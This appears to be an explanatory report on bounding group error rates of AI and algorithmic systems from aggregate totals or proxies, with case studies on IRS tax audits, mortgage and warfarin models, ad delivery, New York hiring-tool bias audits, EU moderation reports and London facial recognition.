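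$$a_i=p+q\,s_i,\qquad b_i=r+t\,s_i.$$

Combining these into the district's overall error rate gives a curve:

$$e_i=p+(r-p+q)\,s_i+(t-q)\,s_i^2.$$

Fitting this curve to the published totals gives an auditor only three coefficients for four unknowns, as Ansolabehere and Rivers pointed out in 1995. Jiang, King and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, derive bounds instead, by letting one contextual effect take any value in a range and calculating the group's rate for each value.

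In a simplified version for the three districts, the rates follow the lines exactly, and $q$ is the change in group A's error rate between a district with no members of group B and one with only members of group B. If $q$ were below −1.6 points, group A's error rate in District 1 would be negative. If it were above 7.9 points, group B's rate in District 3 would be negative. As $q$ rises between those limits, the gap falls from 13.6 points to 10.3. That range is about a sixth as wide as the Duncan-Davis bounds, and the auditor doesn't have to assume the sign of any quantity to get it.

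The bounds are narrow only because of the assumption that error rates follow straight lines. A curve with three coefficients can pass through any three points, so the three districts can't provide evidence against that assumption. An AI system could easily break it. For example, if the operator adds human review only at sites where group B's share is above some level, the error rates would drop suddenly at that level.

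Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 8,430 datasets in which the true group rates were known. They proposed a rule for deciding when to use it, and 88% of the datasets fit the rule. For those, the method narrowed the Duncan-Davis bounds by about 44% on average, and the narrower range contained the true value about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, the method returns the original bounds.

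That is far more evidence than most ecological inference methods have, since earlier researchers had only a dozen or so such datasets. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to AI audits. The 459 datasets in Jiang and colleagues' 2018 preprint came from fields such as public health, political science and sociology, and had an average of 5,165 places each. An AI operator may publish totals for only a few sites, and the contextual effects in its data come from decisions about equipment and staff that may not vary smoothly with the population.

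### Exam results in Rhode Island

Sign assumptions can also narrow the bounds very little. In *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, Moon (2025) studied the difference in pass rates between white and non-white pupils in Rhode Island's 2019 school exams. Moon compared pupils who were alike in whether they were economically disadvantaged and whether they were still learning English.

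The data gave each county's pass rate and the share of its pupils in each category, but not how the categories overlapped. For example, Moon could see how many pupils were white and how many were disadvantaged, but not how many were both. An auditor who wants the error rate for black women has the same problem when an operator reports the composition by race and by sex separately.

For pupils who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, the gap in maths pass rates could have been anything from −97.4 to +89.7 percentage points. Moon assumed that disadvantaged pupils in each county passed less often than otherwise similar pupils. This raised the lower bound only to −90.9 and left the upper bound unchanged. For disadvantaged pupils who already knew English, the assumption lowered the upper bound from +100 to +88.1 and left the lower bound at −100.

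The assumption had a small effect partly because it was about disadvantage, whereas the gap was between white and non-white pupils. Moon also combined school districts into four counties to make the computation manageable, and large mixed units give wide bounds. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of coarse reports and of assumptions that don't address the gap directly, but it doesn't show that assuming a sign is useless in general.

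Moon also tried a much stronger assumption, that pupils with the same three characteristics had the same pass rate in every county. This is a version of Goodman's assumption with more detailed groups. No set of pass rates satisfied both the assumption and the published figures, so the data ruled it out. An auditor can run the same check before using regression. If no pair of constant group rates comes close to reproducing the districts' totals, the groups' error rates must differ between districts.

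### Comparing only similar sites

Researchers have recently tried to make Goodman's assumption more believable by applying it only among similar places. McCartan and Kuriwaki's version, "coarsening at random", assumes that among places with the same values of some observed background variables, the average group rates are unrelated to a place's composition or size. For an AI system, these variables could be the camera model, threshold, amount of human review and completeness of records. The auditor would assume that sites alike in all these respects have the same group error rates on average, regardless of who lives nearby.

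One test of this approach used voter registration in 1,759 Miami precincts, where Florida's records show each person's race and party. Ordinary regression overestimated the Republican share by 9 percentage points among both white and Hispanic registrants and gave impossible negative figures for black and Asian ones. Much of the difficulty arose because Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters and live in particular areas. With controls for Cuban origin, income, age, past election results and other variables, the error fell to 2 points for white registrants, 0.4 for Hispanic ones and 2.5 for black ones. The estimate for the small Asian group remained very uncertain.

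Controls don't always work this well. In tests from *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, every method overestimated how differently racial groups voted. Controls can also remove the variation the method uses. For the 1968 election, a county's enslaved population in 1860 would be a sensible control, but it predicts the black share of the population so closely that controlling for it leaves little difference in composition to compare. An AI auditor would have the same problem if nearly all the old cameras were in areas where group B lives.

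The auditor also needs enough sites. A control variable can affect the two groups differently, so even one control raises the number of coefficients to four, too many to estimate from the three districts. And the operator has to publish the site information.

Since an auditor can rarely be sure of having every relevant variable, McCartan and Kuriwaki added a sensitivity analysis. It asks how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to change the conclusion. They adapted a result from research on cause and effect to show that

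$$|\text{bias}|\le \rho\, S\, C_\gamma\, C_\alpha .$$

The auditor can calculate the scale factor $S$ from the data. $C_\gamma^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in error rates that the unmeasured variable explains, and $C_\alpha$ depends, very roughly, on how much of the remaining variation in composition it explains. $\rho$ measures how closely those two influences are correlated and is at most 1. The auditor can then report a "robustness value", the strength an unmeasured variable would need to account for the whole estimated gap.

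With only three districts, a simpler calculation serves the same purpose. Let $\lambda$ be the average difference in error rate, for members of the same group, between a district made up entirely of group B and one with no members of group B. It follows from Elzayn and colleagues' formulas that

$$\text{true gap}=\text{regression gap}-(1-\gamma)\,\lambda = 15.3-0.35\,\lambda .$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, regression gives the right gap. If $\lambda$ is 10 points, the gap is 11.8 points, and if it is 15.3 points, the gap is 9.9 points, the same as the neighbourhood model's estimate. The gap is within a regulator's tolerance of five points only if $\lambda$ is at least 29 points. A value that large is hard to believe when the highest error rate in any district is 15%, but the agency could try to defend it with evidence about its sites.

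## What have fairness audits without demographic labels found?

Auditors who lack demographic labels often have more data than totals. They have a record of each decision and some information about each person, such as a surname and an address, but they don't know the person's group. They use a second source, usually a census, to find what share of people with that surname or address belong to each group. An observed variable used this way in place of group membership is called a proxy.

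Each value of a proxy works like a very small district. Suppose an auditor could see the welfare agency's individual records, and 200 claimants shared a surname and a neighbourhood. If 97% of people with that surname in that neighbourhood belong to group B, then about 194 of the claimants are in group B and 6 are in group A. If the model got 10 of the 200 wrong, at least 4 of those errors were about members of group B. If only 60% of such people belonged to group B, any split of the 10 errors would be possible.

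An auditor who groups claimants by surname has thousands of strata. The demographic makeup of each stratum is less certain than a district's, because it comes from a census of everyone with that surname rather than a count of claimants.

### Two data sets that nobody can join

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou work out what an auditor can learn from two separate data sets. One has each person's proxy and decision, and sometimes the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. The other has proxies and group membership but no decisions. The auditor can't match people across the two because the data sets share no identifier, such as a social security number.

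An auditor without demographic labels can provably get a single figure for the gap between groups only if the proxy determines either the group or the outcome of every person. In the audits of education ads, region determined everyone's group, and on the day of the welfare agency's faulty update, the date determined the outcome. A surname rarely determines either, however many records the auditor collects.

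The possible values form an interval. The auditor can calculate its ends by treating each proxy value as a district and applying the formula for districts. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that the resulting limits on the gap between two groups are sharp.

False positive and false negative rates are harder to estimate, because the auditor doesn't know how many of the honest or fraudulent claims came from group B. Suppose 100 claimants share a surname and 90 belong to group B. Of their claims, 30 are fraudulent, and the model caught 20 and missed 10. Group A has only 10 people, so at least 10 of the caught frauds were group B's. Group B's false negative rate is highest, at 50%, if it had only 10 of the caught frauds and all 10 of the missed ones. It is lowest, at zero, if all the missed frauds were group A's.

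For two groups, a formula still covers this case. With more groups or extra assumptions, there is no formula, so a computer has to try many values for each group's unknown number of frauds and solve a separate optimisation problem each time.

### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus, Mao and Zhou tested the method on US mortgage applications, where public disclosure data include each applicant's race, so the true gap is known. They hid the race of 14,903 applicants with incomes of up to $100,000 in 2011 and 2012, and used the full disclosure file to link race to two proxies, county and income. The file contains no names, so they couldn't test surnames as a proxy. It also doesn't show who defaulted, so they compared only approval rates.

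Every interval contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would not have narrowed them much. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the interval. Neither proxy predicted well who got a loan.

They then assumed that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually as income rises, using the strongest form of this assumption that the data allowed. With income as the only proxy, this was enough to show that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants, or at about the same rate. It didn't show how large any gap was, or whether white applicants did better or worse than Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

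Their other test had much better proxies. Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus, Mao and Zhou built an algorithm that recommends a high or a low dose, using data on 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose best dose was known. They compared groups by true positive rate, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. The proxies for race were the patients' variants of two genes and the other medicines they took.

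The genetic variants alone showed that the true positive rate was lower for Asian patients than for the others. Adding the medicines also showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the other two groups combined, and that the gap between white and Asian patients was large. Even with both proxies, it remained unclear whether the rate was higher for white or Black patients.

The genes worked well because they predict both a patient's race and the required dose, which the algorithm was trying to estimate. Few fairness audits have comparable data. Surnames, for example, may predict ethnicity well but rarely help much in predicting whether a model will make a mistake.

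### How surnames and addresses mislead

The usual proxy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address to estimate the probability that someone belongs to each racial group. Suppose 12% of the population belongs to group B, so the odds of membership are 12 to 88. If a surname is three times as common in group B as outside it, having that surname triples the odds. If members of group B are also five times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood, living there multiplies the odds by five. Someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood then has a 67% probability of belonging to group B.

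This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among members of the same group. That is often false, because relatives and recent migrants tend to live near each other.

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong gap in error rates. Suppose 60% of the people with some name and address belong to group B, and the model is wrong about 5% of group B and 2% of the rest. The overall error rate for that name and address is 3.8%. An auditor who splits the errors 60 to 40, in line with the probabilities, estimates a 3.8% error rate for both groups and misses the gap of 3 percentage points.

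Inferring race can also exaggerate the true gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou cite two studies of mortgage data, by Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2016), which found that it tends to do so. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2019), who found that results were very sensitive to the cutoff, the probability above which a researcher counts someone as a member of a group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

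An auditor who uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to infer race needs an accurate estimate of the gap between groups, which depends on whether BISG's mistakes about race are related to the outcome. Defenders of BISG usually point out that it assigns people to the right group more often than older proxies do, but that alone doesn't make the estimated gap accurate.

### Who gets a tax audit?

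The largest study of this kind is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the study estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. It then used the biases of this proxy to set limits on the racial disparity in audit rates.

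They then estimated the gap with the neighbourhood model and with Goodman's regression, using each taxpayer's probability of being Black in place of a district's composition. In the neighbourhood model, each taxpayer counts towards the Black audit rate in proportion to that probability and towards the non-Black rate in proportion to the remainder.

Suppose 8,000 taxpayers each have a 5% probability of being Black and an audit rate of 0.4%, while another 2,000 have an 80% probability and an audit rate of 1.5%. Weighting each taxpayer by these probabilities gives audit rates of 1.28% for Black taxpayers and 0.46% for others, a gap of 0.8 points. Regression fits a straight line to the two audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 100%, which gives a gap of 1.5 points.

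The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold:

- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Weighting then gives too small a gap.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability of being Black. Regression then gives too large a gap.

Monotone ecological inference later applied the same reasoning to totals for places.

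Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both conditions to hold. Black adults are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules about who can claim a child. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher at some low incomes.

The researchers checked the two conditions against North Carolina's voter register, which lists race as voters reported it. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to their voter records by name and address, and both conditions held. The conditions still held after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. The main weakness is that the check covers only registered voters whose tax and voter records matched, and the match rate in North Carolina was 47%.

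The estimated gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and everyone else was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large when the IRS audits only about one return in 190. At that gap, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The researchers got similar results for several other years between 2010 and 2018. They also cite Derby and colleagues (2024), who found a racial gap in audit rates among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

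Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among these claimants, the gap was between about 2.0 and 2.9 points. Among everyone else, the two estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the researchers could not confirm the second condition for this group. In the North Carolina sample, the group's true gap was slightly larger than the regression estimate, which was supposed to be the upper limit.

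The IRS chose about three-quarters of the audited credit claims through an automated program that uses rules and risk scores, without manual review. Since the program doesn't use race, Elzayn and colleagues looked for another cause of the racial gap in audits. They simulated different selection rules on returns that the IRS had audited at random. A rule targeting wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one targeting the most unpaid tax of any kind selected them less often. So the gap depended largely on which kind of mistake the IRS chose to look for.

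### Why the names alone didn't show the direction

Elzayn and colleagues report that, without the two conditions, the intervals from applying the method of Kallus, Mao and Zhou to the same data were consistent with either a higher or a lower audit rate for Black taxpayers.

If the IRS audits 0.53% of returns and about 12% of taxpayers are Black, the Duncan-Davis bounds on the audit rate for Black taxpayers minus the rate for other taxpayers run from −0.6 to +4.3 percentage points. The national totals therefore don't show which group is audited more often. Names and addresses help only where they identify race almost perfectly. If 95% of the people with a given name and address are Black, the other 5% is still far larger than the share of returns that the IRS audits, so everyone audited in that group could be someone who isn't Black.

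The range of 0.81 to 1.34 points is about a ninth as wide as the range calculated from the totals. Nearly all the useful narrowing came from the two conditions, which the researchers could defend only because they had race labels for some of the taxpayers.

### Gaps in false positives and true positives

Calculating a false positive rate, unlike an audit rate, requires knowing who deserved an audit. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended the tax method to such rates. To compare false positive rates, the auditor calculates both estimates using only the people whose true outcome was negative. The two conditions must then hold among those people.

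They tested this on voters in six southern US states whose records list race. In each state they trained a model to predict who voted in the 2016 general election, then took 150,000 records and revealed the true race for 1,500, or 1%. They used those 1,500 to check the two conditions and all 150,000 to calculate the limits.

The limits contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, in every state and for all three measures tested: the rate of positive predictions, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus, Mao and Zhou's method, whose intervals consistently stretched from −50 to +50 points. The narrower limits almost always showed which group had the higher rate.

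The method needs the probability that someone is Black among people with the same name, address and true outcome, but a census gives only the probability among everyone with that name and address. If non-voters with a certain surname are more often Black than voters with it, the census figure is wrong for comparing false positive rates. The test also used labelled voters drawn at random from the records under study, but an auditor who relies on volunteers to state their race can't assume that the volunteers resemble everyone else.

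### Ads, where the auditor sees only totals

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025), studied a case closer to an aggregate-only report. The platform tells an advertiser only how many people in each region saw an ad. In their earlier audit of education ads, they used voter lists that record race, so they could treat each region's count as a count of one race. Only a few US states publish such lists. Elsewhere, an auditor would have to infer race from names and addresses, and some of the people counted as Black would not be Black.

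These audits measure bias by running two ads at the same time to the same audience. The measure, called skew, is the difference between the two ads in the share of viewers who are Black.

Inference errors were common. The researchers applied BISG to North Carolina voters and assigned people to a group when their probability of belonging to it was above 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

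Suppose an audience of 10,000 is half labelled Black and half labelled white. The platform shows the first ad to 5.2% of Black people and 7.8% of everyone else, and the second ad to 6.5% of everyone. The table shows what the auditor would see if the labels were perfect and if they were as inaccurate as those in North Carolina.

| Labels | First ad: viewers labelled Black | Second ad: viewers labelled Black | Skew |
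|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 260 of 650 (40%) | 325 of 650 (50%) | 10 points |
| Inferred race | 325 of 696 (46.7%) | 325 of 650 (50%) | 3.3 points |

The wrong labels reduce the measured skew by two-thirds, to 3.3 points, which is not statistically significant with this many viewers. Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model of ad delivery, inference errors always make skew look smaller and never create it where there is none. In their simulations with an audience of 10,000, wrong labels hid skew when the platform showed the first ad to Black people at between about 74% and 92% of the normal rate. A larger audience or a higher cutoff made this less likely. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but excluded more people from the audience.

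The correction works backwards from the totals. For the first ad, the platform reports one count for each of the two regions. If the auditor already knows how often the labels are wrong, these counts are enough to calculate the normal rate of delivery and how far the platform departs from it for Black people. The auditor then estimates how many people of each race actually saw each ad. In the example, the corrected skew is 8.3 points, which is statistically significant. It isn't 10 because the audience is about a third Black instead of half.

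The correction gives one figure where the bounds would give a range, so it must rest on an assumption. Imana and colleagues assume that the platform treats all Black people in the audience alike, whether or not the auditor labelled them correctly from their names and addresses. Under the second condition in the tax study, a system does the opposite and treats people of the same race differently when their names and neighbourhoods differ. An ad platform could easily do this, since it may learn from where people live or what they click on. Inferred race could then make the skew look larger than it is.

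The researchers tested the correction only on simulated ads, which followed the same model as the correction. They therefore knew the true skew but couldn't show whether real platforms fit the model. They also treated the error rates as exact and left random variation in them to later work.

### Is the middle of the interval a good estimate?

Ramineni and colleagues offer some support for reporting the midpoint of a wide interval. In their bank example, neither the bank's files nor the census shows how savings differ between ethnic groups in the same occupation. The researchers reduced savings, ethnic group and occupation to yes-or-no variables, which left two unknown numbers. They tried 100 values of each unknown and kept the combinations that fitted the data.

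They repeated this for 25,000 simulated cases and deliberately made the two sources disagree in most of them. The range of possible gaps in approval rates always contained the true gap, but it was 56.9 percentage points wide on average. They also averaged all the possible gaps in each case, which gives roughly the midpoint of the range. This average differed from the true gap by −0.2 points across all cases, and they concluded that it is reasonably accurate in most cases.

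That conclusion is much too strong. The average difference of −0.2 is small because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The differences had a standard deviation of 15.1 points, so an auditor who used the average in a single case could easily be wrong by 15 points.

Even the cancelling of errors depends on how the researchers drew their cases. They picked the true populations at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of shares that add up to 100%. In its usual form, this distribution is symmetric between the two ethnic groups, so a case that favours one group is as likely as a case that favours the other by the same amount. Guessing a gap of zero every time would also have given an average error close to zero.

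If the distribution is also flat, meaning that every possible population is equally likely, the result is close to circular. Among simulated cases with the same published figures, the true gaps are then spread evenly over the possible populations, so their average equals the researchers' estimate.

Differences in wealth between ethnic groups are common and usually favour the same groups, so real populations don't come from a flat distribution, and the true gap in lending rates will often lie well to one side of the midpoint of its possible range. Suppose everyone at the bank has the same occupation, half belong to each ethnic group, half have savings, and the bank lends only to those with savings. The gap could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the midpoint is zero. But if 70% of one group and 30% of the other have savings, the true gap is 40 points.

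An auditor can still report a useful finding from the range without choosing a point in it. Ramineni and colleagues also tried the method on Adult, a data set for predicting income, and compared the sexes by the ratio of their rates of favourable predictions. Every possible ratio was under 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators may suspect discrimination.

### What made an interval narrow?

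| Case | Information beyond outcomes and a proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, by county and income | None | All intervals include zero |
| Warfarin, by genes and medicines | None | Rate lower for Asian patients and higher for Black patients than for the rest; white against Black unclear |
| Tax audits | Two conditions, checked on 2.5 million matched voters | 0.81 to 1.34 points |
| Voter turnout | The same conditions, checked on 1,500 voters per state | Direction almost always clear |
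| Simulated ads | Error rates of the labels and a model of delivery | One corrected figure |
| Simulated banks | None | 57 points wide on average |

The warfarin study is the only one in the table where a proxy alone clearly showed the direction of the disparity, and that proxy was a direct cause of the outcome. The tax and turnout studies used an ordinary proxy and narrowed their ranges with evidence about its errors.

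The size of the data set mattered much less. The tax study had nearly 10,000 times as many records as the mortgage study, but without the two conditions it couldn't show the direction of the gap either.

In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues repeated their estimates without names, using only the racial make-up of each taxpayer's neighbourhood, and the results hardly changed. This check matters most to an auditor who has only published totals, because both estimates then depend only on the number of returns and audits in each neighbourhood. An outsider could have calculated them from a table of those totals and a census. However, the evidence for the two conditions came from individual tax records that no outsider could have seen.

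## Do published AI reports contain the numbers the bounds need?

Operators now publish totals for hiring tools, content moderation, police facial recognition and chatbots, but none of the reports below gives all three numbers that the Duncan-Davis bounds need: the number of decisions, the number of errors and the group's share of the decisions. An auditor can sometimes work around the gap by assigning people whose group is unknown to groups in every possible way, or by trying a range of values for the group's share.

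### Hiring tools in New York

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to publish a yearly bias audit of the automated tools they use to screen applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the audit to report the selection rate for each sex and race, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. US employment regulators use a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio, known as the four-fifths rule.

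Auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. They must state how many such applicants there were, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, then

$$\frac{k}{a+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{k+x}{a+x}.$$

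At both ends, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected all of them at the lower end and selected all of them at the upper end.

Idiro Analytics' *Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026) gives the numbers the bounds need. It covers 12.5 million applications scored by a tool from the company Phenom, and counts an application as selected if its score was above the median for that job.

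| | Applications | Above the median | Published rate | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,595,169 | 2,715,723 | 48.5% | 42.6% to 54.9% |
| Women | 6,089,989 | 3,051,765 | 50.1% | 44.4% to 55.8% |
| Unknown or other | 783,578 | ? | ? | |

The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is lowest, at 0.85, when the low scorers among the applicants of unknown sex are men and the high scorers are women. The opposite arrangement gives 1.10. An outsider can therefore conclude that the tool met the four-fifths rule for men and women, but can't tell which sex had the higher rate.

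The published totals support a pass on the four-fifths rule for sex, but not for race. The published rate for white applicants is 0.87 times the rate for Asian applicants, but 984,640 applications had no usable ethnicity, and including them could lower that ratio to 0.69, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Idiro Analytics reported no evidence of bias and concluded that the tool treats groups equitably.

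Gerchick and colleagues' method can make the range for an impact ratio too narrow, because it holds every other group's rate fixed. For white applicants at Phenom, it gives a minimum of 0.70. But if 500,000 of the unknowns were high scorers of two or more races and the rest were low-scoring white applicants, people of two or more races would have the highest rate, and the impact ratio for white applicants would be 0.57.

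### When most applicants are unknown

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 83% of them were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audit stated the number of these applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure allows for all of these applicants being in one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. The researchers doubted that assumption too, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who don't.

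Some recent audits have far more applicants whose group is unknown than applicants whose group is known. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers a model that matches candidates to jobs. The company had race data for 15.4 million candidate records and none for another 85.6 million. It reports that 64.8% of Black candidates scored at or above the median. Once the candidates of unknown race are allowed for, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

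A small number of unknowns can also matter if the published ratio is close to 0.8. In PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), 70.3% of applications from Asian people passed, compared with 86.2% for the highest group, a ratio of 0.81. PwC excluded applications of unknown race without stating how many there were, but its total by sex is 3,668 higher than its total by race, so there were at least that many. If about 800 of those were failed applications from Asian people, and the other groups' rates stayed the same, the true ratio would be below 0.8.

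An auditor can occasionally recover a missing total from elsewhere in the same document. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (June 2026) covers another Eightfold product, which interviews job applicants and scores their answers. It lists 1,250 men, 395 women and 1,235 people of unknown gender. We can calculate from these counts and the published rates that between 18% and 94% of women scored at or above the median.

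But the audit also has a table by age, which covers all 2,880 applicants. Its rates imply that about 2,092 people scored at or above the median. About 1,237 of them appear in the table by gender, so the other 855 or so were of unknown gender. Using the age table narrows the possible range for the women's rate to 38–92%. The women's rate was then between 0.45 and 1.59 times the men's, compared with 0.24 to 2.02 without the age table. BABL AI published a ratio of 0.99 and passed the tool.

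The same audit's table by race has no unknowns because the applicants in it aren't real. Eightfold had too little data on race, so it used a language model to simulate the candidates and indicated race only through their names. Bounds calculated from that table would describe the simulation. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports they collected, including one where a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

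### What the hiring audits leave out

An auditor can't calculate error rates from selection rates alone, because they can see how many women the tool selected but not how many of the women it rejected would have done the job well. In the terms used earlier for fraud, the audits give decision rates without base rates, so a group's false negative rate could have almost any value.

Pooling is another problem. The insurer Swiss Re posts the Phenom audit on its website, but the audit combines 260,985 job postings and has no separate figures for Swiss Re. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which pooled applications showed little bias, but a job-by-job analysis showed much more. In that study, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool recommended their group at less than 80% of the leading group's rate. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers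 found that New York's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

Pooling only widens the Duncan-Davis bounds, but in these audits it can mislead readers, who may assume the single published ratio applies to every job. A tool that favours Asian applicants for half its jobs and white applicants for the other half could have a pooled ratio close to 1.

### Content moderation in the European Union

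The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content, and the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the figures they must publish. Platforms used to choose their own formats, but the first reports on a common template were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template asks for breakdowns by type of content, member state and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. None of these breakdowns is by ethnicity or nationality.

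One example is the report by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, on the second half of 2025. Its Danish page, *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), offers eleven data files, including one on automated moderation and one on appeals. Snap released its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, and anyone using the February files should check them against it.

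An auditor first has to find out what a platform's error indicator measures. *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, an article from Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, mentions precision, recall and accuracy. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of removals that were correct. If precision is 96%, 4% of removals were wrong. But a user may care more about the share of acceptable posts that the platform removes, and calculating that requires the number of acceptable posts.

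The group composition also has to cover the same cases as the indicator. To bound a group's share of wrongful removals, an auditor needs the group's share of all removals. A survey of who uses the platform wouldn't give that share, because some groups post more than others and some write more about subjects that trigger removals.

When errors are common, totals reveal little about the error rate for any one group, as the European Commission's figures on appeals show. The Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or 49.5 million. If people of some nationality made a tenth of the appeals, or 16.5 million, they could have won all of them or none. Even a group that made half the appeals could have won anywhere from 0 to 60% of them. These figures cover human decisions as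 well as automated ones, and they leave out errors that nobody appealed.

### Can language stand in for ethnicity?

The Act also requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. An auditor can therefore read from the report whether moderation is less accurate in Estonian than in German. Using language as a stratum to estimate accuracy by nationality or ethnicity is much harder.

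Suppose 4% of a platform's removals of Estonian-language posts were errors, and Estonian citizens wrote 97% of the removed posts. For every 100,000 removals, there were 4,000 errors, and at most 3,000 of them could have involved posts by other people. The error rate for Estonian citizens was therefore between 1.0% and 4.1%. This range is useful, but it covers only what they wrote in Estonian. Their posts in English would be in a stratum with posts by people from every member state.

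Suppose the error rate was also 4% for posts in German, and Turkish citizens wrote 5% of the posts the platform removed. The error rate for their posts could be anything from 0 to 80%. Most ethnic minorities are in this position, because they often write in the majority language of the country where they live. Others write in a language such as Arabic, which isn't an official language of any member state, so the platform doesn't have to give a figure for it.

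Language figures also omit some decisions. Checkstep quotes a rule that excludes a removal from language-specific accuracy if the problem was only in the images. If a platform's image filter wrongly flags one group's religious dress as extremist material, those errors may not appear under any language.

An auditor could approximate nationality more closely if platforms broke down their figures by both language and member state. Posts in Russian from Latvia, or in Hungarian from Slovakia, would come mostly from a recognisable minority. But this would work only if platforms reported the number of removals and errors for each combination of language and state, and if the minority wrote nearly all the posts in that combination.

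### Facial recognition in London

Unlike the other operators, London's Metropolitan Police publishes the ethnicity of people affected by its system's errors. Eight of its 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 were about black people, but it doesn't publish how many of the three million faces it scanned belonged to black people.

An auditor can deal with a missing denominator by calculating the result for a range of possible values. If $k$ of $E$ errors were about a group, and the group made up a share $s$ of the people scanned, then

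$$\frac{\text{group's rate}}{\text{everyone else's rate}}=\frac{k}{E-k}\times\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With eight of 10 false alerts, the ratio is $4(1-s)/s$. The table uses three million scans.

| Black share of faces scanned | False alerts per million black faces | Per million other faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.7 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 13.5% | 19.8 | 0.8 | 26 |
| 20% | 13.3 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 1.1 | 6 |
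| 60% | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |

The 13.5% in the table is the black share of London's population in the 2021 census. The share in the crowds in front of the cameras may have been quite different. If an auditor could show that between 15% and 40% of the faces were black, the rate of false alerts for black people would be between 6 and 23 times the rate for others.

The BBC reported the force's claim that the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that also depends on what share of the faces were black. Suppose the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone and each false alert was independent of the others. If 20% of the faces were black, the chance that eight or more of 10 false alerts would be about black people is about 1 in 13,000. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the imbalance is significant unless black people made up at least about 44% of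 the faces. The force could still be right if its cameras were mostly in places where black people made up that much of the crowd, or if one person set off several alerts.

Ten false alerts are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, even if the composition is known. If the black share were exactly 20%, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 3 to 155. Scanning more faces would narrow that interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about composition.

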